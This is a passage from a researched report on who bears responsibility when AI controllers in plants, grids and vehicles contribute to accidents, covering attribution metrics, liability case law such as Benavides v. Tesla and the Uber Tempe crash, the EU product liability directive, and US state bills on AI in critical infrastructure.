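*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) also uses a structural causal model, but compares the whole system with a human working without AI. In this system, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a human. The people who introduced the AI are blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than with a human alone. Any money or time the AI saves can reduce their degree of blameworthiness.

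For a particular mistake, Qi and colleagues ask whether a human alone would also have made it and whether the AI flagged the case.

| Would a human alone have made the same mistake? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The human who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

One test of this calculation used chest X-rays, with a weak image-recognition program as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The combined system made 158 mistakes. The stronger program would have avoided 73 of them on its own. It would still have made the other 85, but the weak program had flagged only two of those. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 mistakes. An inquiry that considered only who was officially in charge of diagnosis might have blamed the doctor for all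 of them.

Flagging would have made no difference to the 83 mistakes in the middle row, because the stronger program would have got them wrong too. Qi and colleagues accept that it may seem odd to hold the AI responsible for these, but they do so because a trustworthy AI should ask for help when help might be useful. The scheme therefore mixes role responsibility with causal responsibility. If an AI can't deserve blame, its share presumably passes to the designers or the owner.

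The scheme can also be too harsh on the human. It would hold the person responsible for a mistake on a flagged case even if the case was so hard that no competent person could have got it right. It also has no good way to assign responsibility when the AI flags a case but its suggestion misleads a person who would have been right alone, as automation bias would cause.

The scheme would be difficult to use in a plant. Qi and colleagues could show the same X-ray to both programs, but nobody can rerun a night shift without the AI controller, although a simulator might give a rough idea of what would have happened. Qi and colleagues also leave sequences of decisions to future work, and an AI controller that moves a valve every minute makes hundreds of connected decisions in a shift.

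### Counting the options left to the operator

An AI controller can also contribute to an accident by leaving the operator with few safe things to do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, developed a measure of this for traffic. They count the moves that a road user could make without a collision, given what another road user actually did. They then count how many there would have been if the other had made the expected move:

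score = (safe moves if the other had acted as expected − safe moves left) / safe moves if the other had acted as expected

In one example, two cars are in the same lane. The car in front would have six safe moves if the car behind stayed still. The car behind moves forward one space, which leaves the car in front five safe moves, so the car behind scores (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17. A score of 1 means a car left the other car no safe moves, and a negative score means it gave the other car more safe moves.

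The score depends heavily on which move is treated as the norm. If the norm is for both cars to move forward one space, the same action scores 0. If the norm is two spaces, it scores −0.25, because the car behind has left more room than expected. Someone has to choose the norm before calculating the score, and George and colleagues say this is difficult to do for every situation.

The idea fits a bad handover in a chemical plant well, although this work doesn't cover chemical plants. Suppose an AI controller lets the liquid in a column fall very low before handing over to the operator. At the expected level, the operator would have had ten safe settings for the drain valve, but now has only two. The AI's score is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. This score stays the same whatever the operator does next, so it separates the position the AI left from the operator's own mistakes. Applying it to a real column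 would be harder, because whether a setting is safe can depend on what happens over the next few hours.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to continuous movement. It uses the range of accelerations that would avoid a collision over a short period, rather than a count of moves. A robot that cut across a pedestrian's path reduced this range by 30 percent and scored 0.3. A valve also moves continuously, so this version is closer to what a plant would need, although the researchers consider it too slow to run in real time.

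The same paper describes a serious flaw. If two road users accelerate towards a third from opposite sides and leave it no safe move, each scores 0 because the other would have hit the third anyway. Similarly, if one AI controller in a plant opened a drain too far while another cut the feed, and either action alone would have emptied the column, both would score 0 for an accident they caused together.

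In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) address this by also calculating scores for groups. They replace the actions of everyone in the group with the expected ones at the same time, so the pair of controllers would score 1. The method also ranks group members, placing those who reduce someone's options alone, or only in combination, above those who make a difference only because of what others have already done. In a simulation of a robot crossing a group of pedestrians, the group scores showed that the robot and one pedestrian had together restricted another pedestrian, which neither had done alone.

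For the two controllers, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each 1/2 without a separate calculation for the pair. The group method is more useful for working out how many safe options the operator had left. So far it has been tested only on simulated movements on a grid, and it ignores what anyone knew or intended.

### One approval, five results

The measures can give different results for even a simple accident. Suppose a program recommends opening a drain, the operator approves, and the pump below runs dry. The operator normally rejects 1 percent of the program's recommendations. A separate gauge showed the level was already low, and an operator working alone would have read it and left the drain shut.

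| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entropy score | 0.08 for the operator, if the program recommends opening and closing equally often |
| Degree of responsibility, 1/(N+1) | 1 for the operator and 1 for the program |
| Degree of blame | 0.005 for an operator who saw a 1 in 200 chance of harm; 0.9 if the gauge should have shown that the chance was 90 percent |
| Comparison with a human alone | No clear answer: the operator would have avoided the mistake alone, but the program did leave the decision to the operator |
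| Reduction in safe options | 0 for the program, because the operator could still refuse |

The entropy score describes the operator's usual influence on the program's recommendations, so it would have been the same if the pump had been fine. The scores of 1 show that the accident needed both the recommendation and the approval. The program's 0 shows that the operator still had a safe choice, though not whether there was time to recognise it. An inquiry would probably learn most from the two figures for blame, because they show that the judgement of blame depends on the gauge and on whether the operator should have read it.

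A court that divides compensation between several parties needs shares of the damages that add up to 100 percent, and none of these figures is such a share.

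## How do courts divide liability between operator, owner and manufacturer?

A judge or jury compares what each party did with what the law required. Where the law calls for shares, they set percentages by judgement, not by calculating an entropy score or counting safe options. Who pays also depends heavily on who employed whom, who has money or insurance, and what kind of loss the victim suffered.

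### One accident and the possible claims

Suppose an AI controller sets the drain valve on a distillation column. The controller's vendor sends an update that makes it react badly when a level sensor sticks. The sensor then sticks, and the controller opens the drain too far. The only operator on shift is also running a second unit, where several alarms have gone off, and notices the falling level two minutes too late. The pump below the column runs dry, its seal fails, and hot liquid burns a painter from an outside firm who has stepped over a safety barrier. The painter's damages for medical bills, lost earnings and pain come to $1 million. Repairs and lost production cost the owner another $2 million.

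In a negligence claim against the operator, the court would consider what a reasonably careful operator would have done in the same position. An operator who had to handle two units and a series of alarms alone may well have met that standard, and the claim would then fail.

If the operator was careless, the painter can claim from the owner instead. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of its staff in the course of their work. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) points out that the employer doesn't need to have contributed to the harm at all.

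The owner may also have been negligent itself, for example by leaving one person to run two units or by installing the update untested. This claim can succeed even if the operator did everything possible. Courts often judge a company's care by the standards of its industry, but few standards exist for learned controllers. Ryan and colleagues find little agreement on good practice for safe machine learning. They suggest that a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, can be evidence of who had which duties and whether they carried them out.

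The painter would probably sue the vendor under product liability law. He would have to show that the controller was defective and that the defect caused his burns, but under strict liability he wouldn't have to show that the vendor was careless. The difference can be small in practice, because many American states require a claimant who challenges a design to show that a safer one was feasible, which is close to showing that the designers should have done better. American courts also disagree about whether software on its own is a product.

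The claims would change if the painter worked for the owner. In most American states, an injured employee receives fixed benefits from workers' compensation insurance without proving fault, and in return cannot sue the employer for negligence. An employee who wants full damages therefore has a strong reason to sue the vendor. Since most people on a plant site at night work there, vendors could face more of these lawsuits than their share of the fault warrants.

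### Dividing the bill

Suppose the court assigns 50 percent of the fault to the vendor, 40 percent to the owner (10 for the operator's lapse and 30 for the staffing) and 10 percent to the painter for crossing the barrier. Under comparative fault, a victim's compensation is reduced by the victim's own share of the fault, so the painter is due $900,000 of the $1 million in damages. In many American states, a claimant who was mostly to blame gets nothing, and in a few, so does a claimant who was even slightly to blame.

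How much the painter receives can depend on whether each defendant is liable for only its own share (several liability) or for the whole amount (joint and several liability).

| Rule | If everyone can pay | If the vendor is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | The vendor pays $500,000 and the owner $400,000 | The painter receives $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability | The painter can collect $900,000 from either company, which then claims the other's share back | The owner pays $900,000 and cannot recover the vendor's share |

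When a defendant has no money, several liability leaves the loss with the victim, while joint liability leaves it with whichever other defendant is solvent, even one that was only slightly at fault. A vendor's insurance may therefore matter as much as its software to an owner who buys a controller from a small start-up.

The owner and vendor may also have agreed in advance on who would bear the cost, through a contract that caps what the vendor owes or requires the owner to reimburse the vendor for claims. Courts generally enforce such terms between companies, but the painter can still claim from both because he or she never signed the contract.

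The same contract will probably decide most of the owner's $2 million loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a shipping case that many state courts have followed, the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer must rely on the contract, not product liability, when a product damages only itself. The owner might still use product liability for damage to other equipment, such as the pump, but a claim for lost production alone would usually fail.

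### Why operators seldom pay but can still be punished

In principle the painter could sue the operator as well as the owner, but he would gain little, because the owner has more money and is liable for the operator's negligence anyway.

An owner who has paid damages could in theory recover the money from the operator. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a British lorry driver reversed into a fellow employee, who was also his father. The employer's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the employer's name and won. The decision caused such unease that British insurers agreed not to bring these claims unless the employee had acted wilfully or in collusion. German labour courts also protect employees, excusing them from paying for slight negligence and usually dividing the loss between employer and employee for moderate negligence.

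An employer can't protect an operator from criminal liability as it can from civil liability, because an insurer can't serve the operator's sentence. Prosecutors must prove a greater degree of fault than civil claimants, and with stronger evidence, so an ordinary lapse seldom leads to a conviction. But for many offences they must also prove what somebody knew or intended, which is easier with one operator on a control-room video than with a company whose decisions passed through a dozen people.

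Safety law gives prosecutors another way to charge the company. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which Ryan and colleagues describe, makes organisational failures a crime, and Esso was convicted over Longford under similar legislation. The British Act also requires individual employees to take reasonable care.

An owner can dismiss an operator without going to court, and in most of the United States it doesn't have to give a good reason, though a union agreement may require one. An operator can therefore lose their job over an accident even if no court would have found them negligent. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs blame for an AI system's outputs. The owner usually absorbs liability for damages, though, while the operator is more exposed to prosecution and dismissal.

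### Benavides v. Tesla

No published judgment divides liability for an accident at a plant run by a learned controller. The closest large verdict involves a car whose driver was supposed to supervise its automated driving.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but Tesla requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

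McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case went to trial against Tesla alone. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it wasn't designed for and because it did too little to keep them attentive, and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla answered that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

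In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. The figures below for Tesla's share of the damages come from Parameter, a financial news site.

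| | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the whole loss | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 percent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

The split of fault therefore determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed. If the jury had assigned Tesla only 10 percent of the fault, Tesla's share of the compensation would have dropped to $12.9 million, but the jury could still have added a large punitive award for the company's own conduct.

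Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. After the trial, Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report on the ruling, the company also argued that a reckless driver's crash did not by itself show that Tesla had recklessly disregarded life. Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

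Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, lists the appeal as pending and filed a brief in July urging the court to reject a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a vendor of AI controllers could defend itself by showing that its rivals' products had no better safeguards, which would be easy while the industry is new.

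The appeal also concerns the size of the punitive award. The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. Tesla says the parties agreed before the trial to a limit of three times its own share of the compensation, which the plaintiffs dispute, according to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*. Tesla's limit would be 3 × $42.6 million, or about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. A limit of three times the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

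The verdict shows that a jury can find a supervisor plainly inattentive and still hold the manufacturer partly responsible for making inattention easy. But even if it survives, other courts won't have to follow the jury's percentages, and few similar cases reach a jury. In September 2026, Tesla settled another lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, in California, on confidential terms shortly before trial (凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026).

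### The safety driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez's role was much closer to a control-room operator's than McGee's was, because her job was to watch the machine. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was alone in a test car that Uber's automated system was driving through Tempe, Arizona. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road.

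The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its earlier record of her movement. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the system finally identified the danger, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent needless emergency stops. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the car maker's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and some months earlier had cut the crew from two people to one.

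The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors. It also listed where Herzberg crossed and Arizona's lack of oversight.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

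Uber paid, while its employee was prosecuted. Elish's moral crumple zone only partly describes Vasquez, because she chose to look at her phone and had the control and knowledge to prevent the death. But Uber, which had removed her colleague and delayed the braking, also had both well before that night. If Florida's jury had heard the case as a civil claim, it could have assigned each of them a percentage of the fault. A criminal court tries only the defendants a prosecutor brings before it, and convicting Vasquez didn't require comparing her fault with Uber's.

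Some governments may make it easier to prosecute companies for what their AI does. *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) quotes the Australian lawyer Avinash Singh as saying that no Australian offence covers harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence". Singh expects planned reforms to create an offence of failing to prevent such harm. The reforms are aimed at developers of the most advanced AI, so they may not apply to the maker of a valve controller.

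### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, victims in the European Union should find it easier to claim from the makers of faulty software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and defines software, including AI systems and programs used over the internet, as a product. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable even if it was not at fault.

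The new rules cover only products that a company first sells or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to a controller already in use by then. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December in the original text.

#### The manufacturer's control

Under the old approach, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. This makes sense for a pump, but less for a controller that the vendor can change every month. The Directive therefore introduces the concept of the "manufacturer's control", which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else. During that time, the manufacturer can't use this defence for a defect that comes from its software, from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

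In the invented accident, the vendor would be liable for the bad update even if the original controller had been faultless. If the vendor had instead sent a correction that the owner never installed, the vendor might not be liable. The Directive's preamble says that a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update when supplying or installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control.

The preamble also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, for example by learning, remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The programmer of Matthias's Mars vehicle might deserve no blame, but a vendor selling such a controller in the EU would generally still have to pay compensation.

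The vendor still has one defence that could matter a great deal for learned controllers. It isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A vendor might argue that no known test would have revealed how a neural network responds to one rare combination of readings. A court could answer that the risk of such unexpected responses is well known. Countries can refuse to allow this defence, and Finland will continue to do so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

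An owner can also become a manufacturer. The Directive's definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use, so it probably covers an owner that trains its own controller. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. If the owner's engineers retrain the vendor's controller in a way that the vendor neither authorised nor foresaw, and this creates new risks, the owner may be liable for the result. The vendor doesn't consent to retraining merely by leaving it technically possible. Even continuous learning can be a substantial modification, and the controller then counts as newly put into service on the date of the change. To know which of them is liable, owners and vendors will need to agree on who may retrain the controller and record who did.

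#### Proof

The painter would still have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. But he usually has no access to the controller's design or test results, so the Directive gives him several kinds of help:

- Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, in a form he can understand.
- The court presumes that the controller was defective if the vendor withholds that evidence, if the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
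- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, he need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.

The vendor can try to rebut each presumption. The painter doesn't have to explain how the neural network works, or even why its workings make his case harder to prove.

These rules help victims to claim, but not every bad outcome is a defect. A controller is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and judges will have to decide what that means for equipment most people have never heard of. A vendor can't make up for missing safety with a long list of warnings. Under the preamble, foreseeable use includes the behaviour of a machine user who loses concentration. A controller that is safe only if its operator stays alert through an uneventful night may therefore be defective.

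#### Who pays the painter, and who gets nothing

If several companies are liable under the Directive, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A mistake by the operator or owner does not reduce what the vendor owes the painter. The vendor must compensate the painter and can then try to recover part of the money under national law. A court may reduce the award for the painter's fault in crossing the barrier.

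Under a rule like this, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation, less anything McGee had already paid, instead of 33 percent of it. (European courts generally award much less for such injuries, and most don't award punitive damages.)

The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes property used only for business, damage to the defective product itself, and purely financial losses. The painter can claim for his burns, but the owner can't claim its $2 million under the Directive, and a factory next door that had to close for the day can't claim its losses either. Businesses have to rely on contracts, insurance or the national law of negligence. The European Commission had proposed a second law to make negligence claims involving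 AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

#### How far countries have got

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with a draft law, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal.

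Germany has since caught up. Its parliament passed a new product liability law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) complains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline.

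The delay affects victims because one private party generally can't sue another under an EU directive until national law has adopted it. Judges must interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. So a painter burned in Austria early in 2027 could have a weaker claim than one burned in Germany by the same version of the same controller.

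### Would Britain's handover rule suit a plant?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility according to who or what is driving at the time. The government approves self-driving features, and each has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the car drives itself. While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". This person can't be convicted of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding, but still has other duties, such as insuring the car and being fit to take over.

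When the car needs the person to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and give them enough time to do so. It must keep driving safely during that period, and must deal safely with a person who fails to respond. The user-in-charge's immunity ends when the period ends. The regulator can fine the authorised entity or withdraw its approval. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

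Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim without waiting for a dispute over fault to be resolved. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

Parts of this approach would work well in a plant. In the night shift described earlier, an analyser failed at 2 am and the AI controller handed two valves to the operator. Under a British-style rule, the controller would have to hold the column steady for a set period after the alarm, and the operator would not be responsible for its actions until that period ended. An owner could not rely on a handover that gave the operator only three seconds or assumed that somebody would always respond. The controller would need its own safe fallback. Compensating injured people before deciding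 who is liable would also suit a plant, because experts can take months to reconstruct an accident.

Other parts fit badly because a user-in-charge is allowed to stop watching the road, but an operator's main job is to watch the process. If the law excused operators from everything that happened while the AI was on, it would excuse one who saw the column emptying and did nothing. A fairer version would excuse operators for the AI's moves but not for ignoring a danger they noticed and had time to stop.

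Timing is also harder, because a column may go wrong before the operator has had time to understand the situation. A car can usually fall back on slowing to a stop, but some processes are dangerous to stop suddenly, and a power grid has no equivalent fallback.

A rule that divides liability by the time of handover works only if one side is in charge at a time. In a plant, the AI and the operator may be working different valves on the same column at once. And if the AI has let the liquid fall dangerously low before it hands over, the rule would hold the operator responsible for a danger the AI allowed to develop. For a plant, the rule would have to cover each valve separately and account for the state of the process at handover.

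### Why blackout victims seldom recover

A blackout can harm millions of people at once, and the law protects electricity companies from most of the resulting claims. Much of this protection comes from the tariff, the schedule of prices and terms that a regulator approves for all of a utility's customers. American tariffs commonly exempt the utility from liability for interruptions caused by ordinary negligence. The usual justification is that a utility has to serve everyone at regulated prices. It can't charge a factory extra for the millions the factory might lose in an outage, so if the utility had to cover that loss, all its customers would pay for it through their bills.

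Customers can usually still claim for gross negligence, which is carelessness so serious that the company failed to take even slight care. This is hard to prove, but New York juries found it after the blackout of July 1977, which left most of the city without power for about a day. Lightning had knocked out several transmission lines north of the city. The control-room operator at the utility, Consolidated Edison, failed to cut off some customers in time to save the rest, although the state's power pool urged him to. In one case, a grocery chain called Food Pageant sued over spoiled food and lost business. The jury found gross negligence, and New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the verdict in 1981. The company paid the damages, and the operator's conduct was part of the evidence against it.

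New York City and a group of public bodies then brought their own claim. In *Koch v. Consolidated Edison* (1984), the Court of Appeals held that the company could not reopen the finding of gross negligence. The court allowed them to seek compensation for physical damage to their property, including damage by looters, but not for overtime for police and other emergency staff, or for lost taxes and transit fares.

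In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the court held that Con Edison owed no duty to a tenant who fell on his building's dark stairs during the blackout, because he had no contract with the company for the lighting there. Julius Strauss, who was 77, was going to the basement for water because the blackout had stopped the building's electric pump. He was a Con Edison customer for his own flat, but his landlord paid for the lighting on the stairs. The court reasoned that it had to keep the number of possible claimants manageable. The dissenting judges objected that nobody had shown that paying people like Strauss would ruin the company.

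| Who claimed after the 1977 blackout | Result against Con Edison |
|---|---|
| Food Pageant, for spoiled food and lost business | Won |
| The city and public bodies, for physical damage to property | Could claim |
| The same bodies, for overtime and lost revenue | Could not claim |
| Strauss, for his fall on the landlord's stairs | Could not claim |

A victim can therefore prove that a utility was grossly negligent and still receive no compensation. The body that runs the grid may also be immune from lawsuits. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT, the non-profit that manages most of the state's grid, has the same immunity as a branch of the state.

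The EU's product liability rules would help only some blackout victims. They treat electricity as a product, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network company liable under the earlier rules when a surge damaged household appliances. A family whose freezer burned out in a surge might therefore have a claim, but a café that lost only a day's trade would not, because its loss is purely financial.

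If a utility's AI controller caused a blackout while dispatching power stations, these limits would probably apply in much the same way. A software error would not in itself be gross negligence. American claimants would have to show that the people who chose, tested or supervised the controller were extremely careless, for instance by ignoring repeated failures in trials. The controller's maker might have no such tariff to protect it, but a court worried about unlimited claims could still find that the maker owed no duty of care to millions of people it had never dealt with.

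## What do regulators require when AI controls critical infrastructure?

Courts decide who pays after an accident, but regulators impose duties beforehand, most of them on the company that runs the plant or grid and some on the makers of its equipment. The operator on shift has few such duties, though many of the rules depend on what that operator can do.

Montana and the European Union have passed laws that deal specifically with AI in infrastructure. Most other rules for grids, chemical plants and nuclear reactors apply regardless of what equipment the owner uses. A law about AI has to specify when AI is in control, and neither law sets a percentage for this. That was hard to specify even for the single night shift described earlier, where measures of AI control ranged from 5 to 92 percent.

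### Montana's law and its first draft

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, mainly protects people who own and use computers. It allows the government to restrict lawful computing only for an interest "of the highest order", a test that is very hard to meet (MultiState, *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, 2025).

Under the act, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) also requires companies to develop a risk management policy when they deploy a "critical" AI system that controls a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part". Existing law lists 22 categories of such facilities, including power plants, water systems and major factories.

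The first draft, also titled Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), would have required much more.

| | First draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any system based on machine learning | Only "critical" AI |
| Switching off | The deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No requirement |
| Contents of the policy | A fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework for managing AI risks |
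| Timing | The deployer reviews and tests the policy every year | The deployer develops it after putting the AI into use, with no deadline |

The draft would have required owners to maintain some of what operators need for real control. Applied to Yokkaichi, where ordinary automation had never managed the two valves, it would have required the owner to keep people who could work them by hand and to prove it in a test each year. Under the act that the Montana Legislature passed, an owner can comply with a document that no operator has read, or with a plan prepared under federal requirements. The act contains no penalty for failing to write a plan.

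Legislators also changed the list of reasons that can justify restricting computing. The draft included ensuring that people could shut down the AI and take back control. The final version replaced this with ensuring that the facility develops a policy. The list is open-ended, so a city or state agency could still try to require an off switch, but it would have a weaker case in court.

The act is carelessly drafted in places. It cites an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It also defines a deployer as any individual, company or other organisation that "utilizes" an AI system. Read literally, that definition could include the operator on shift, but legislators presumably meant the owner, because an operator can't set company policy.

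### Does advice count as control "in part"?

Suppose a program recommends opening a drain valve and the operator opens it. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) partly determines whether the Montana law applies. Under its definitions, an AI system includes software whose recommendations can influence a physical environment. The system is "critical" if it makes a "consequential decision" or is "a substantial factor" in making one.

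This wording seems to cover at least some advice from AI. If an operator rejects only one recommendation in a hundred, the program is clearly a substantial factor in what happens to the valve. The AI at Yokkaichi would also have been a substantial factor during the stage when operators typed in the settings it proposed.

But the AI must also "control" the facility, and people don't normally say that an adviser controls anything. The act also excludes several kinds of software, such as programs that only prepare information for a human assessment. Another exclusion covers technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language, provided that a usage policy forbids unlawful content. A language model that advises grid operators, such as eGridGPT, would therefore probably be exempt even if the operators followed its advice closely, though a program that displayed the same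 advice as a number might not be.

Even an owner whose AI sets valves directly could try to use the act's exclusion covering AI intended for "a narrow procedural task". The owner could argue that keeping the liquid level in one column steady is such a task. This argument would be weak if a mistake could cause a fire, but the act doesn't rule it out.

The biggest uncertainty is what "consequential decision" means, because the act doesn't define it. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same term for decisions about people, such as job or loan offers. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, moving a valve would not be a consequential decision, and the duty would cover almost nothing in a control room. A court would probably avoid this result, because the legislature wrote the duty for infrastructure. On the most sensible reading, advice counts when operators routinely act on it and no exclusion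 applies. An owner in doubt could write the policy anyway, which takes little effort.

### Bills in other states

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would apply to anyone who implements or operates AI that controls critical infrastructure "in whole or in part". It is somewhat stricter than Montana's law because the required policy would have to conform to a recognised framework, not just take one into account. The company could write the policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. A committee approved the bill, but the full House had not passed it by August 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392*.

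Ohio's bill is clearer about advice. It exempts AI that can only perform procedural or preparatory "nonexecutive tasks" or carry out decisions a person has already made. A program that can recommend a valve setting but can't send it to the valve would probably be exempt. An AI controller probably wouldn't be, even if the operator had chosen the target level, because the controller determines how far to open the valve.

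Other versions drop the duty and keep only the permission to regulate. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators, lists risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure as a valid reason for government restrictions. New Hampshire's HB 1124 did the same, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026). Legislators sent that bill for further study instead of passing it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

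California state senator Jerry McNerney has proposed much more direct human control. His bill, SB 833, would require a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve its actions before it carries them out, with some exceptions. These duties would fall on state agencies, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025), so they wouldn't apply to a private refinery. AGORA's *California SB 833* notes that the bill would also direct the state's technology department to provide AI safety training. An Assembly committee held the bill back in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

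Requiring approval for every action would turn an AI controller into an adviser. In the hypothetical night shift, the AI made a move every minute for 11 hours, so the operator would have had to approve 660 moves. Few people could review that many carefully, yet an inquiry might later treat each approval as a real decision.

McNerney introduced another bill, SB 1011, in February 2026. It would require human oversight of AI in power and gas networks, according to *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). In the version summarised in GovBuddy's *SB 1011*, the state's utilities commission could forbid a power or gas company to use an AI model that would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. Violating the commission's orders is a crime. A closely matching text on BillTrack50 would require qualified staff to be able to override the software. It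 would also require utilities to file a safety plan with a regulator before using high-risk software in live operation, which Montana doesn't require.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest ordinary duties to "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The classification therefore depends on the AI's intended purpose rather than how much of the system it controls.

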